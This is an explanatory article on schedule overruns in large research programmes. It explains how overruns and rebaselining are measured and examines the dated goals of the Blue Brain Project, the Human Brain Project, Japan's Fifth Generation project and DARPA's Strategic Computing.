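# Schedule overruns in large multi-year AI research programmes

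## What counts as an overrun, and how research programmes set their dates

A schedule overrun is the amount by which a project takes longer than its plan allowed. Auditors and academics have measured overruns in railways, spacecraft and government software for decades. Large research programmes in artificial intelligence (AI) and neuroscience also miss their dates, but their delays are harder to measure than the late opening of a bridge, because there may never be a day when everyone accepts the answer to a scientific question. Governments have paid for decade-long attempts to simulate the brain and to build intelligent machines, and since 2023 AI companies have published target dates for their own research. Many goals with such target dates have been met late, scaled back or replaced.

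### The terms of a research plan

A programme is a set of research projects with a shared goal, budget and end date, and usually lasts several years. People call the largest and most public ones flagships. "Flagship" is also the formal name of an EU funding scheme that gives a programme about €1 billion over about ten years.

A milestone is a dated checkpoint at which a stated result should exist. The EU's *HE Programme Guide* (2025), written for applicants to the research fund Horizon Europe, adds that it should be possible to verify that a milestone has been achieved. It also allows milestones that are decisions, such as the partners' choice of which of several technologies to develop further. A deliverable is a concrete output, such as a dataset, a report or software, that researchers owe the funder by a set date. The EU uses the word more narrowly, for reports that let officials monitor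 the project, so a project can submit all of these on time and still lack the result it set out to get.

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number that managers use to track a programme, such as its count of publications or users. In *HBP At The Halfway Point*, Mortensen (2018) reported that one software platform of the Human Brain Project, a European flagship, had 502 active users, 29% more than in May of that year. Such numbers are easy to collect, but they can rise for years without indicating how far the programme is from its main goal.

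The baseline is the first approved schedule, against which auditors measure delay. Rebaselining means replacing that schedule with a later one, which resets the measured delay to zero. Descoping means meeting a date by delivering less than originally promised.

### Calculating an overrun

The formula is short:

schedule overrun = (actual duration − planned duration) ÷ planned duration

If a funder approves a four-year project and it takes six years, the overrun is (6 − 4) ÷ 4, or 50%. Published figures come in two easily confused forms. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022), which compares space missions at NASA and SpaceX, uses the ratio of actual to estimated duration, which would be 1.5 for this project. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) subtracts one from that ratio, which gives 0.5, or 50%.

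An overrun measures the error in a forecast, so even a fast organisation can have a large one. SpaceX took about 49 months on average to get from the decision to build to a first successful launch, compared with 82 months at NASA, yet Ansar and Flyvbjerg found SpaceX just as optimistic about its schedules as NASA. A slow programme has no overrun if it was scheduled to take fifteen years and takes fifteen.

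Whether a project counts as late depends largely on when its official schedule is set. The US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviews NASA's large projects every year, and GAO's *NASA* (2026) explains that NASA sets a project's baseline only after preliminary design. Of the 36 projects under review, 17 had not reached that point, so they had no approved date to miss. The baseline also includes reserves, which are spare time beyond the project manager's working schedule, so a project can fall months behind that schedule before it is officially late.

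Research on transport projects has found the same difficulty in measuring cost overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) distinguishes the formal decision to build from the "real" decision, the earlier moment when the parties actually commit. Estimates are usually lower at that earlier moment, so measuring from the formal decision tends to understate the overrun. For a research programme, the real decision may well be the public announcement, which can come months before anyone signs a grant agreement.

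Project managers prefer to measure overruns from a later baseline. The managers of two large Danish links, the Great Belt and the Øresund, argued for using a later budget, drawn up after politicians had changed the designs and the project companies had taken over. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) rejects this and uses the figure decision-makers had when they approved the project, because the purpose is to find out whether they decided on good information. The later baseline is reasonable for judging the managers' own performance, but whether a project kept its original promise has to be measured against the original date.

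### What rebaselining does to the figures

In another version of the four-year project, everyone can see at the end of year 3 that the plan will fail, and the funder approves a new plan that ends after five years and nine months. The project finishes at six years, as before.

| Schedule used for comparison | Planned | Actual | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, counted from the start | 4 years | 6 years | 50% |
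| New plan, counted from the start | 5.75 years | 6 years | 4% |
| New plan, counted from the end of year 3 | 2.75 years | 3 years | 9% |

Rebaselining, which replaces a programme's original target date with a later one, can make a two-year delay look like a three-month one. NASA's Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, an experimental supersonic aircraft, first flew in October 2025, more than three and a half years after its original baseline date but only one year after its rebaselined date, according to GAO. Rebaselining can have an even larger effect on reported costs. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) describes how the Pentagon told Congress that the unit cost of the F/A-22 fighter had fallen by 0.33% in the four months since the latest rebaselining, but did not report that it had risen by 72% over the previous 143 months.

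Rebaselining is not dishonest in itself. Managers cannot run a project by a schedule that nobody can meet, and GAO accepted that a new baseline then serves a real purpose. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) surveyed a random sample of 180 major US federal computing projects and estimated that agencies had rebaselined 48% of them, about half of those more than once. GAO objected that the new figure hides the old one. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report cost growth against both the original baseline and the current one, and readers of a research programme's progress reports would benefit from making the same two comparisons.

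### Four outcomes of a missed goal

A programme that misses a goal may deliver it late, deliver something smaller, replace it with another goal, or abandon it. Only late delivery has a measurable overrun, because the formula needs the date when the programme completed the promised result. Using the completion date of a smaller result can give an overrun of zero, even though the programme did not deliver what it promised. A replaced or abandoned goal has no completion date.

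NASA's projects in 2026 include examples of all four outcomes. The supersonic aircraft flew later than planned. The agency reduced its role in a Japanese-led precipitation mission, leaving only scientific expertise and the launch. It paused a planned space station in lunar orbit and shifted to infrastructure for the lunar surface. It also cancelled a project to demonstrate electrified aircraft propulsion.

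NASA stopped work that year on an upgraded version of the Space Launch System rocket. GAO reported that the project was still within its approved schedule at the time, with one month of reserve left. The project therefore has no schedule overrun on record, even though NASA abandoned it, and its projected cost overruns will also drop out of the auditors' totals. Any average that covers only finished projects leaves out cases like this one. Research programmes change their goals fairly readily, so for them such an average probably understates how often the original promise failed.

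Funding for a fixed-term programme stops on a set date, barring an extension, whether or not the science is ready. The programme then closes with no overrun, even though some of the promised work has been delayed past that date or dropped. Because the end date is almost no use for measuring delay, one has to compare the original goals with the results.

### Where the dates come from

An EU flagship has a planned term of about ten years because its funding scheme provides for that length, and officials then divide the term into successive grants. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, shows that the Human Brain Project's first grant agreement covered only an opening "ramp-up" phase. Later agreements, as Mortensen listed them in 2018, were to last two, two and three years. At the outset, nobody was under contract to deliver results in year ten. Each renewal brings a new work plan,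 so the goals can change without anyone formally admitting that the old ones failed.

The US defence research agency DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence services, IARPA, tie dates to tests. DARPA programmes typically run for four to six years in phases, and researchers have to meet numerical targets in each phase. The practice goes back to George Heilmeier, a former DARPA director. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists the eight questions he wanted every proposal to answer, including how long the work will take and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. A recent example is CLARA, a programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning. When an applicant asked whether one such combination would be enough for the first phase, DARPA (2026) pointed to a minimum in the phase's metrics.

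This arrangement makes failure visible early. A team that misses its numerical targets at the end of a phase may not get another phase, and the goal is then more likely to be abandoned than long delayed. Some milestones don't depend on research results, though. In CLARA, according to Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, the agency pays for demonstrations, reports and taking part in programme-wide events. A contractor can earn some of those payments without any scientific success.

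A company that publishes a roadmap, as Anthropic has done for its safety research, can set its own dates without an outside funder's approval and revise them at any time. An honest revision is more useful than a date that everyone has stopped believing, but the original dates, which are the baseline for measuring an overrun, are lost unless someone kept a copy of the first version.

### What kind of thing the goal promises

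Goals also differ in how their completion can be checked. Some are countable quantities, such as a number of neurons mapped or hospitals connected. These are the easiest to follow, because an observer can count what has been done so far and estimate from the pace when the rest will be finished.

Other programmes promise to reach a performance score. In the 1980s DARPA's Strategic Computing programme aimed to build expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules, that could hold 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 per second. Existing systems managed about 2,000 rules at 50 to 100 per second, according to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of the programme. Such a target makes it clear whether the programme passed, even if the test was a poor measure of the ability the sponsor wanted.

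A programme may instead promise infrastructure, such as a computing platform, a database or a shared laboratory. Its opening date is quite easy to meet, because a first version with few functions and few users still counts as open. Mortensen reported that reviewers of the Human Brain Project praised its platform development in June 2018 but also asked for more usability and for "clear and verifiable targets".

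Understanding is the hardest of these to set a date for. CORDIS records the hope that research on the brain would yield "profound insights into what makes us human", next to a commitment to build the first versions of six platforms. An auditor can check on a given day whether the six platforms exist, but can check the insights only if the researchers first turn them into something testable, such as a prediction that only a correct theory would get right. Funders partly acknowledge this problem. The EU separates a project's results from its wider impacts on science and society, which it generally expects some time after the project has ended. A programme that promises both platforms and understanding can report success on the platforms and say little about the understanding.

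This difficulty is especially acute in interpretability, the field of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. A present-day AI model consists of billions of numbers or more, set during training, and its developers can read every one without knowing what they compute together. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer those computations, somewhat as a programmer might reconstruct a program's source code from the finished file. If it succeeded, developers could look inside a model for a hidden flaw or a tendency to deceive, and would depend less on how the model behaves in tests. The central goal is to understand the model. Researchers can turn parts of that goal into scores, for instance by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether a second team can find it with interpretability tools, but it is debatable how much of the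 goal such a test captures.

### Five explanations of delay

Explanations for why programmes miss their dates fall roughly into five groups:

- Optimism: planners sincerely expect their own work to go better than similar work has gone before, an error that psychologists call the planning fallacy.
- Deliberate overpromising: planners doubt the date and state it anyway, because a modest promise might lose the money to a rival.
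- Unforeseen scientific obstacles: the plan was reasonable given what people knew, and the problem turned out to be harder.
- Organisation and resources: the science was feasible, but money, staff, equipment or cooperation between the partners fell short.
- Changes of goal: sponsors or researchers decided along the way that they wanted something else.

Optimism and deliberate overpromising are difficult to tell apart from the outside because, as Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) point out in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, both produce the same inaccurate forecast. Flyvbjerg and Budzier expect optimism to explain more where political and organisational pressure is low, and overpromising, which they call strategic misrepresentation, to explain more where it is high. A contest for a billion-euro grant looks like the high-pressure case, though that alone doesn't show that any particular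 applicant misled anyone.

Asking managers why they rebaselined helps only a little. In GAO's survey of computing projects, the reasons they gave most often were changes in requirements, objectives or scope (55%) and changes in funding (44%). Some also cited inaccurate original baselines, but few managers would volunteer that they had known a baseline was wrong when they proposed it. The categories also overlap. A project that is already late may drop some requirements to keep its date, and its manager can then truthfully record a change of scope.

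## Records of the brain-simulation projects

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded two programmes to simulate a brain in a computer. The Blue Brain Project ran at EPFL from 2005 to 2024 with Swiss government funding. The Human Brain Project (HBP), the European flagship, ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions. Both started with the same method and largely the same goal. Markram directed Blue Brain throughout, but the HBP removed his executive power in its second year.

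Most brain modellers treat each neuron, or brain cell, as a simple unit so that they can study many at once. Markram wanted to include each cell's branches and its ion channels, the tiny pores that determine when it fires an electrical pulse. *Brain in a Box* (Nature, February 2012) described his plan to get one level working before starting the next: ion channels, then neurons, then small circuits, and eventually the whole brain. Because nobody can measure all of the roughly 100 trillion connections, or synapses, in a human brain, Markram (2012) proposed to find the rules by which neurons connect, generate the connections from those rules, and correct the rules wherever the simulated tissue behaved differently from real tissue.

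### Blue Brain's dates and results

Blue Brain's early progress was quick. In 2005, by Markram's account, modelling a single neuron took a powerful computer and a three-year PhD. By 2008 his team was simulating about 10,000 neurons as a cortical column, a tube-shaped piece of the brain's outer layer about half a millimetre across. On 22 July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain, saying "We can do it within 10 years." Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019) quoted the prediction on its tenth anniversary.

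In June 2012 Markram wrote in Scientific American that the first human brain simulations might be running by about 2020 if the funding came through. A graphic with the article gave 2014 for a complete rodent brain and 2023 for a complete human one. Within three years of the Oxford talk, the date for a complete human brain had slipped by about four years. In 2020 Mackenzie asked him whether he had failed (*The Markram Interviews Part Three*). Markram replied that the brain was not yet complete but that his team had passed most of the key milestones. He expected a first draft of the whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028, and said the human brain was not yet on Blue Brain's roadmap.

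The table compares these dates with the results in the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* and its other publications.

| Target date | Promise | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Complete rodent brain (2012 graphic) | A digital copy of a tiny piece of young rat cortex, about 31,000 neurons, published in 2015 |
| 2019 | Human brain (2009 talk) | An atlas of cell positions in the mouse brain, and a first draft of the connections among 10 million neurons in the mouse neocortex |
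| 2023 | Complete human brain, 89 billion neurons (2012 graphic) | A model of part of the young rat's cortex, with over 4 million neurons and 14 billion connections |
| 2024 | First draft of the whole mouse brain (2020 interview, earliest date) | Algorithms for building model mouse brains, detailed models of several regions, and a preview of a public platform |

The missed 2014 target is the most informative, because it was only two years away when Markram's article appeared. Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment* described the 2015 result as a simulation of a piece of brain the size of a grain of sand. Markram put the number of neurons in a rat brain at about 200 million, so the model contained roughly one in 6,500 of them.

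A general shortage of computing power doesn't explain that gap well. Markram wrote in 2012 that the latest supercomputers could already model a rat brain at the level of cells, and that only the human brain had to wait for machines a thousand times faster. The explanation he gave Mackenzie was mostly that neuroscientists had been much slower than he had hoped to share their measurements openly and agree on common formats. Money was probably a constraint too. In 2012 the board that oversees EPFL asked the Swiss parliament to give Blue Brain 75 million francs for 2013 to 2016, which according to Nature was more than ten times its budget at the time.

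Some of Markram's colleagues made much better forecasts. Kevan Martin, co-director of the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, wrote to Nature in 2012 that he could not imagine anyone getting this level of detail from "more than a few regions of the rodent brain in the next decade". By 2023, Blue Brain had detailed models of a few regions. Martin had reason to worry about his own field's funding, and among enough sceptics, one will usually be right. But he and other critics extrapolated from Blue Brain's first six years of results, which were a sounder basis for a date than the expected growth of supercomputers.

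### What Blue Brain counted as finishing

In its last year, the Blue Brain Project defined "mission accomplished" on its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* page as overcoming "most of the major obstacles" to the semi-automated construction of model mouse brains, and of parts of rat and human brains. The team still aimed to deliver a model of the whole mouse brain, detailed in most regions and simplified in the less familiar ones. After closing, the project declared the mission complete on its website because it had developed "all the main algorithms required" to build faithful digital copies of the brain.

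In 2009 Markram promised a brain, but at the end the project claimed a method for building one, which was a large reduction in scope.

It is unclear how close the Blue Brain Project came to modelling a whole mouse brain. Its *Press Resources* page lists 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, but the team had already reported 88 billion synapses in 2019 for the neocortex alone, so it may never have published a full set of connections for the rest of the brain. The project's October 2024 summary of results mentions "several very detailed models of brain regions" but no model of a complete brain.

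Even if a complete simulated rodent brain had existed at the end of 2024, the work would have taken 19.5 years from Blue Brain's launch in mid-2005, against a planned 9.5, an overrun of about 105%. Measured from June 2012, when Markram's article appeared, it would have taken 12.5 years against a planned 2.5, an overrun of 400%. No overrun can be calculated for the human brain simulation because it has no completion date.

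Markram told Mackenzie that his public remarks had been "vision statements". He said the grants contained narrower scientific milestones, and that independent scientists regularly checked progress against them and reviewed any amendments. He listed ten milestones that Blue Brain had passed, from automatically reproducing a neuron's electrical behaviour to the mouse cell atlas. He gave a year for only two of them and an original due date for none, so the list is little help in judging whether the work was on time.

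### How the Human Brain Project worded its goal

The Human Brain Project's formal goals were more cautious than its founder's public dates. The main goal in its first proposal, of October 2010, was to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain", which could mean almost anything. But the proposers also undertook to completely solve the technological problems of simulating a human brain down to its molecules. They planned to work up through rat, mouse, cat and monkey brains, and said they would need supercomputers at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest then in use. They said it would be a major breakthrough if, as an early result, a detailed brain model could steer around obstacles or remember the location of a reward.

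The consortium submitted its full application in October 2012. By then the aim was an "integrated ICT infrastructure", meaning shared computing and data facilities, for a worldwide research effort "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024, in the official evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*). This wording set no date for the emulation, so there was no deadline to miss.

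Public claims about the HBP were firmer than its grants. Markram said the project would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a Nature article from August 2023. In 2015, Science|Business' *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* still described the project in those terms. Markram later blamed media hype for the gap between the headlines and the grants, although he had made the ten-year promise himself.

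The HBP's goals changed again after it won its award in January 2013. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist at the French national research agency CNRS, took part in the first phase. In *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023), he recalls that the contract with the European Commission differed considerably from the winning entry. The contract gave more weight to databases and supercomputing and less to basic brain science. He thinks the negotiators probably wanted to satisfy the Commission's information-technology directorate, which supplied most of the money, and to reduce pressure from opponents of animal experiments.

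### The open letter and the mediation

The first grant paid for a 30-month "ramp-up" phase from October 2013 to March 2016. In April 2014, six months into it, the HBP's leaders announced plans to sharply reduce experimental work in the next phase. They also intended to dissolve the sub-programme on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour. The sub-programme's 18 principal investigators resigned. Frégnac and Laurent (2014) reported the resignations that September in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* and wrote that they saw the HBP turning into an expensive database project.

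On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter attacking the project's science and management. More than 150 signed at first, and Theil (2015), in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It*, put the eventual number above 800. The signatories asked for an independent evaluation and an external steering committee, and pledged to boycott the HBP's planned "partnering projects". The boycott seriously threatened the project's funding. By Frégnac and Laurent's account, the Commission was to give the core project only about €430 million of the advertised €1 billion. Most of the rest depended on scientists around Europe winning national grants and bringing the money with them.

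The HBP's board responded in September 2014 by starting a mediation. Wolfgang Marquardt of Research Centre Jülich in Germany chaired a committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project. They wrote a 53-page report, and according to Theil all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point.

That report dates from March 2015. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) covered it as news on 24 March 2015, and Research Professional News gives 19 March as the day of publication. Pipa and colleagues date it to 15 March 2014, and slides that the Human Brain Project (2015) prepared for its funders give the same year. That year must be a slip, because the mediation began six months after March 2014.

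The committee made six recommendations about the science:

1. Define a single set of concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in the time it had.
2. Concentrate on a smaller number of activities.
3. Develop several complementary models at different scales, along with the computing platforms to run them.
4. Bring cognitive and systems neuroscience into the project.
5. Set aside part of the budget for open calls to researchers outside the HBP.
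6. Sharpen the mission statement and communicate it clearly and faithfully.

Seventeen months into the ten-year programme, a review committee still had to ask for objectives that the programme could reach in time and for an accurate public description of those objectives.

The board had voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported, and a 22-member board later took over. Zachary Mainen, one of the letter's organisers, was not yet satisfied, saying in Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* that it was unclear whether anyone would act on the scientific recommendations. The Commission had also reviewed the project that winter. In slides for funders, the HBP described the review as positive and said the project had met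 many of its first-year goals, while Science|Business described it as a call for urgent reform.

### From simulation to EBRAINS

Leadership of the HBP passed from EPFL to Jülich, and its emphasis moved from simulating the brain to building tools for people who study it. Three grants funded the project after the ramp-up phase. In 2016 the HBP opened six platforms, for brain simulation, supercomputing, robots controlled by brain models and other purposes. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific research director, told Scientific American that these were "rather independent" at first. Under the grant that began in 2018, researchers concentrated on combining simulations with experimental data. In 2019 the HBP launched EBRAINS, an online collection of brain maps, datasets, models and software with access to supercomputers. From 2020 the project narrowed its research to three areas, most of them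 about how networks in the brain work at different scales, and combined its platforms in EBRAINS.

By the end, the consortium had rejected the idea that had made it famous. Its members wrote in a 2023 white paper, quoted by Frégnac, that a full replica of the brain was "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use".

The project's start and end dates show little of this. Under the 2018 plan, its four grants would have lasted nine and a half years in total and ended in March 2023. The project closed that September, ten years after it began. Judged by dates alone, it overran by about 5%, or not at all against the advertised ten years.

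### The ten-year assessment

Five outside experts completed the official assessment for the Commission in July 2024. They took the HBP's specific objective to be a computing infrastructure that would help neuroscientists collect, share and model data and so understand the brain better. The project succeeded by that standard, and Pipa and colleagues call its results impressive. They count more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies. They also praise a three-dimensional atlas of the human brain with over 200 maps, and progress in computer chips modelled on neurons.

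The figure of €607 million that some accounts give for the EU's contribution to the Human Brain Project is doubtful. Scientific American gives €607 million as the total from all sources, including €406 million from the EU, and Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion* also treats €607 million as the whole budget. Either way, the project received about 60% of the expected €1 billion.

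The HBP exceeded its targets on 9 of its 15 KPIs. The assessors single out those that counted institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data and models to it, and their summary gives no results for the other six. When the project ended, EBRAINS had about 8,475 returning users and 1,491 user institutions. The assessors are much more guarded about how well the simulations capture a real brain. They write that linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour is "still in its early phase" and that most researchers lack the computing power to simulate large models cell by cell.

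They also acknowledge that the human brain is "still not fully understood". This alone is a weak criticism of the HBP, because hardly anyone expected full understanding in ten years. The more serious problem is that the project's numerical targets had so little to do with its original purpose that it could beat most of them without anyone being able to say how much closer it had come to a simulated brain.

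### Frégnac's criticisms and the replies

Frégnac gives the most detailed criticism from inside the project. He had coordinated biology in EU-funded brain-computing projects for almost 15 years before the HBP. His article is an opinion piece, he deliberately concentrates on failures, and he had criticised the project in print since 2014, so his judgements call for some caution. Despite his criticism, he supports the idea of flagships and would like another attempt at a brain flagship.

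He writes that most participants were convinced from the start that nobody was likely to simulate a fully digitised human brain in ten years, and that delivering on the promise was "probably, in most minds, not mandatory". He cites no survey, and "most" may be only his impression. But his account fits what he and Laurent had admitted nine years earlier, that neuroscientists, themselves included, joined the project despite disagreeing with "certain promises used to sell it" because such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again.

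His complaint about evaluation matters more for measuring delay. The HBP redefined, or in his word "renormalized", many of its objectives, and the Commission often replaced its expert reviewers between phases. He argues that this left no common standard for tracking the project from start to finish. A new reviewer can check the current work plan but may never learn what was in the plan before last. This would also undermine any count of the milestones that the HBP missed, since a team could rebaseline a milestone shortly before it was due.

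Frégnac also reports that HBP contracts were on average shorter than those on ordinary research grants, although a ten-year programme should be able to offer long ones. Some French institutions limited postdoctoral researchers to two years because they feared that a law on temporary work would otherwise oblige them to offer permanent posts. Experienced people left, the work lost continuity, and teams made their deliverables less ambitious. The HBP had filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the outset. It planned to spend 7–8% of its budget, or €70–80 million, on administration, as much as on theoretical neuroscience.

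In his view, better management would not have been enough. Researchers still don't know how much detail a useful brain simulation needs. Modelling the pulses that neurons send might be enough, or the simulation might also need to include chemical signals and the cells that support neurons. Until someone settles this, it is hard to say what a complete model would contain, let alone when it will be ready.

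Pipa and colleagues interpret the same changes more favourably. They say the consortium responded fully to the mediation committee's recommendations and kept adapting to new demands, and they recommend its "agile" management as a model for other large projects. On this view, redefining objectives was sensible. Amunts similarly told Scientific American that a project of this size has to learn as it goes. John Ngai, who directs the comparable US programme, the BRAIN Initiative, defended collecting data when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain, and considered EBRAINS a valuable tool.

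HBP scientists build computer models of individual patients' brains. The project's defenders can also cite a trial with 356 people in 11 French hospitals, which is testing whether such models can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. The results were still pending at the time of the assessment. The Commission hesitated over the value of EBRAINS. It rejected a request for €38 million in March 2023, reopened the call in June, and launched a follow-on project with the same sum in January 2024.

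These are good arguments that the money bought something useful, but much weaker ones that the original dates were reasonable. If tools and data were the sensible aim all along, the project's leaders could have said so in 2012, when Markram was offering the public a simulated human brain.

### Which explanations the records support

Optimism and deliberate overpromising could both explain the missed date, though probably for different people. Markram appears to have been sincere. He worked on the problem for two decades, and in 2020 he still called a simulated human brain a "future inevitability". If Frégnac is right, many of Markram's partners joined without ever believing in the date.

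The competition encouraged ambitious goals, because six finalists were vying for two awards of up to €1 billion each. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who had no part in the HBP, told Scientific American that it might not have got funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". This is a plausible guess, but it can't be tested. The Graphene Flagship won in the same round with nearer-term industrial aims, so evidently not every winner needed an extravagant goal.

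Critics had largely foreseen the scientific obstacles. Martin warned in 2012 about the missing detail. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out in 2014 that there was no full map of the brain's connections, no common format for data and no precise hypothesis for the simulations to test. When supporters noted that the Human Genome Project had also faced early critics, Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project's goals were well defined and its problems mostly technical.

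Problems with organisation and funding clearly hurt the HBP, which lost researchers, time and goodwill in its first two years. But Blue Brain, which had one director and one host institution throughout, didn't simulate a human brain either. This suggests that a better organised and fully funded HBP would still have missed the simulation goal. The evidence is fairly weak, since Blue Brain was smaller and used the same contested method.

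Changes of goal are the best documented of the five explanations and the easiest to misread. The plan to drop cognitive neuroscience was a real change of direction, which the leaders chose and then had to reverse. The turn to EBRAINS looks more like a consequence of failure, because the HBP gave up on the full simulation after critics had argued for years that it was out of reach. The new goal therefore explains little about why the old one failed.

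The two projects shared a founder and a method, so they are closer to one case than two, and people still discuss them partly because they failed so publicly. They therefore can't show how often large research programmes miss their dates or how late a typical one is. They also can't show whether a funder that tested results at the end of each phase, as DARPA does, would have stopped the simulation work years earlier.

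## Records of government AI programmes, 1982 to 2026

The effects of regular testing are easier to see in government AI programmes than in the brain projects, because several of the sponsors included tests in their plans. Japan ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from 1982 to 1992, and DARPA responded with Strategic Computing in 1983. DARPA also ran the Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which looked for hidden faults that attackers plant in AI models, started in 2020 and produced its final report in January 2026. Explainable AI and TrojAI are the finished programmes closest to interpretability.

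### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's project aimed to develop intelligent software and a new kind of computer to run it. The main project ended in 1992 and a follow-on ended in 1995. People have mostly remembered the project as a failure.

Colin Garvey, who has written a history of the project, questions that reputation. He writes that the planners ran it as an open, international effort for the public good, with no commercial products in mind. American computer experts described it as a threat to their country's lead in computing and in the world economy. Policymakers in other developed countries believed them and funded their own AI projects. If Garvey is right, many people judged the project by a commercial goal that its planners had never set.

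The Stanford Research Institute had a similar experience with its robot Shakey. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the project produced lasting advances in planning and machine vision, but the institute drew heavy criticism once its funder's expectations changed.

Garvey's defence doesn't cover the technical goal, because the planners did set out to develop intelligent software. In their 2002 history of Strategic Computing, which *ARPA and SCI* quotes at length, Roland and Shiman credit the Japanese project with a substantial contribution to Japan's computing infrastructure, but say it did not put Japan ahead of the United States. *ARPA and SCI* itself reports that most Western evaluations call the project a failure, or at least a poor return on the research money. These verdicts still depend on the rivalry between the two countries, so they don't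 settle whether the project met its own technical targets on time.

### How Strategic Computing got its dates

In the 1960s DARPA funded AI research with few specific objectives. In 1983, however, Congress made money for the new programme conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, according to Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020).

DARPA's leaders disagreed about what those objectives should be. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to advance chips, computers and software broadly and expected useful applications to follow. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted to start from specific military applications and develop the technology they needed. He also thought applications would appeal more to Congress. Cooper was dissatisfied with a first planning document from May 1983, and the version DARPA published in October put the applications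 first. Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA win support for the programme, which cost more than $1 billion over about ten years.

Cooper's approach produced three main applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage a battle. Each needed AI software that did not yet exist. The vehicle needed machine vision, the pilot's assistant needed speech recognition, and the battle management system needed both speech recognition and software that understood ordinary language. All three needed expert systems, and the most ambitious aim was a single general-purpose expert system that could serve them all. The software needed much faster computers, which DARPA hoped to get by connecting many processors in parallel.

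Observers at the time doubted that anyone could schedule breakthroughs like these. They also worried that a lapse in one early part of the plan would affect all the technologies that depended on it.

### How one late component delays the rest

A task that needs several inputs can't start until the last of them is ready:

start of a task = latest finish date among its inputs

finish of a task = start + duration

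In a simplified version of DARPA's plan, with invented durations, the new computers take three years. The expert system needs those computers and takes three more years, so it is due at the end of year 6. The vision system also needs the computers and takes two years, so it is due at the end of year 5. The vehicle needs both systems, and its builders need another two years to put everything together, so it is due at the end of year 8.

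| What happens | Expert system ready | Vision ready | Vehicle finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything arrives on time | Year 6 | Year 5 | Year 8 |
| Vision is one year late | Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Computers are one year late | Year 7 | Year 6 | Year 9 |
| Expert system is two years late | Year 8 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| Expert system is two years early | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 7 |

The vision team can lose a year without delaying the vehicle, because the builders are waiting for the expert system anyway. If the expert system is two years late, the vehicle is also two years late, but finishing the expert system two years early brings the vehicle forward by only one year, because the builders then have to wait for vision. A schedule like this therefore tends to run late even when planners are no more likely to underestimate a task than to overestimate it.

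The more components an application needs, the less likely they are all to arrive on time. If it needs four, and each has an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice the chances are rarely independent, since a delay to the computers would hold up several components at once.

Delays in shared components do the most damage to a schedule. In DARPA's plan, a late expert system would delay the vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the battle-management system. If the expert system never arrived, none of the three could be finished unless its builders settled for something weaker.

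### What Strategic Computing delivered

The programme delivered the computers but not the general expert system. DARPA had promised machines capable of a billion calculations per second by 1992, and *ARPA and SCI* counts the work on parallel computing as a major success. Expert systems did not improve as much, because their designers could not write down enough of what a human expert knows and the programs handled raw data such as images and sound poorly. In 1987, four years into the programme, DARPA was about to end its contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, the companies it had hired to build the general-purpose software. Contractors on the applications wrote their own specialised programs, which were less powerful and less flexible than the planners had envisaged. This let work on the applications continue, but with a reduced scope.

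The eight-ton land vehicle had trouble finding the edge of the road. Roland and Shiman report that its vision system's results varied from one test to the next with the light and the position of the sun. Shadows, asphalt patches and dirt tracked onto the road by other vehicles caused errors. Early in 1986 the engineers fitted a mount that turned the camera as the road curved, and the vehicle began veering from side to side until it ran off the road. They soon fixed the software but had to scrap the mount because the 40-pound camera stripped its gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly.

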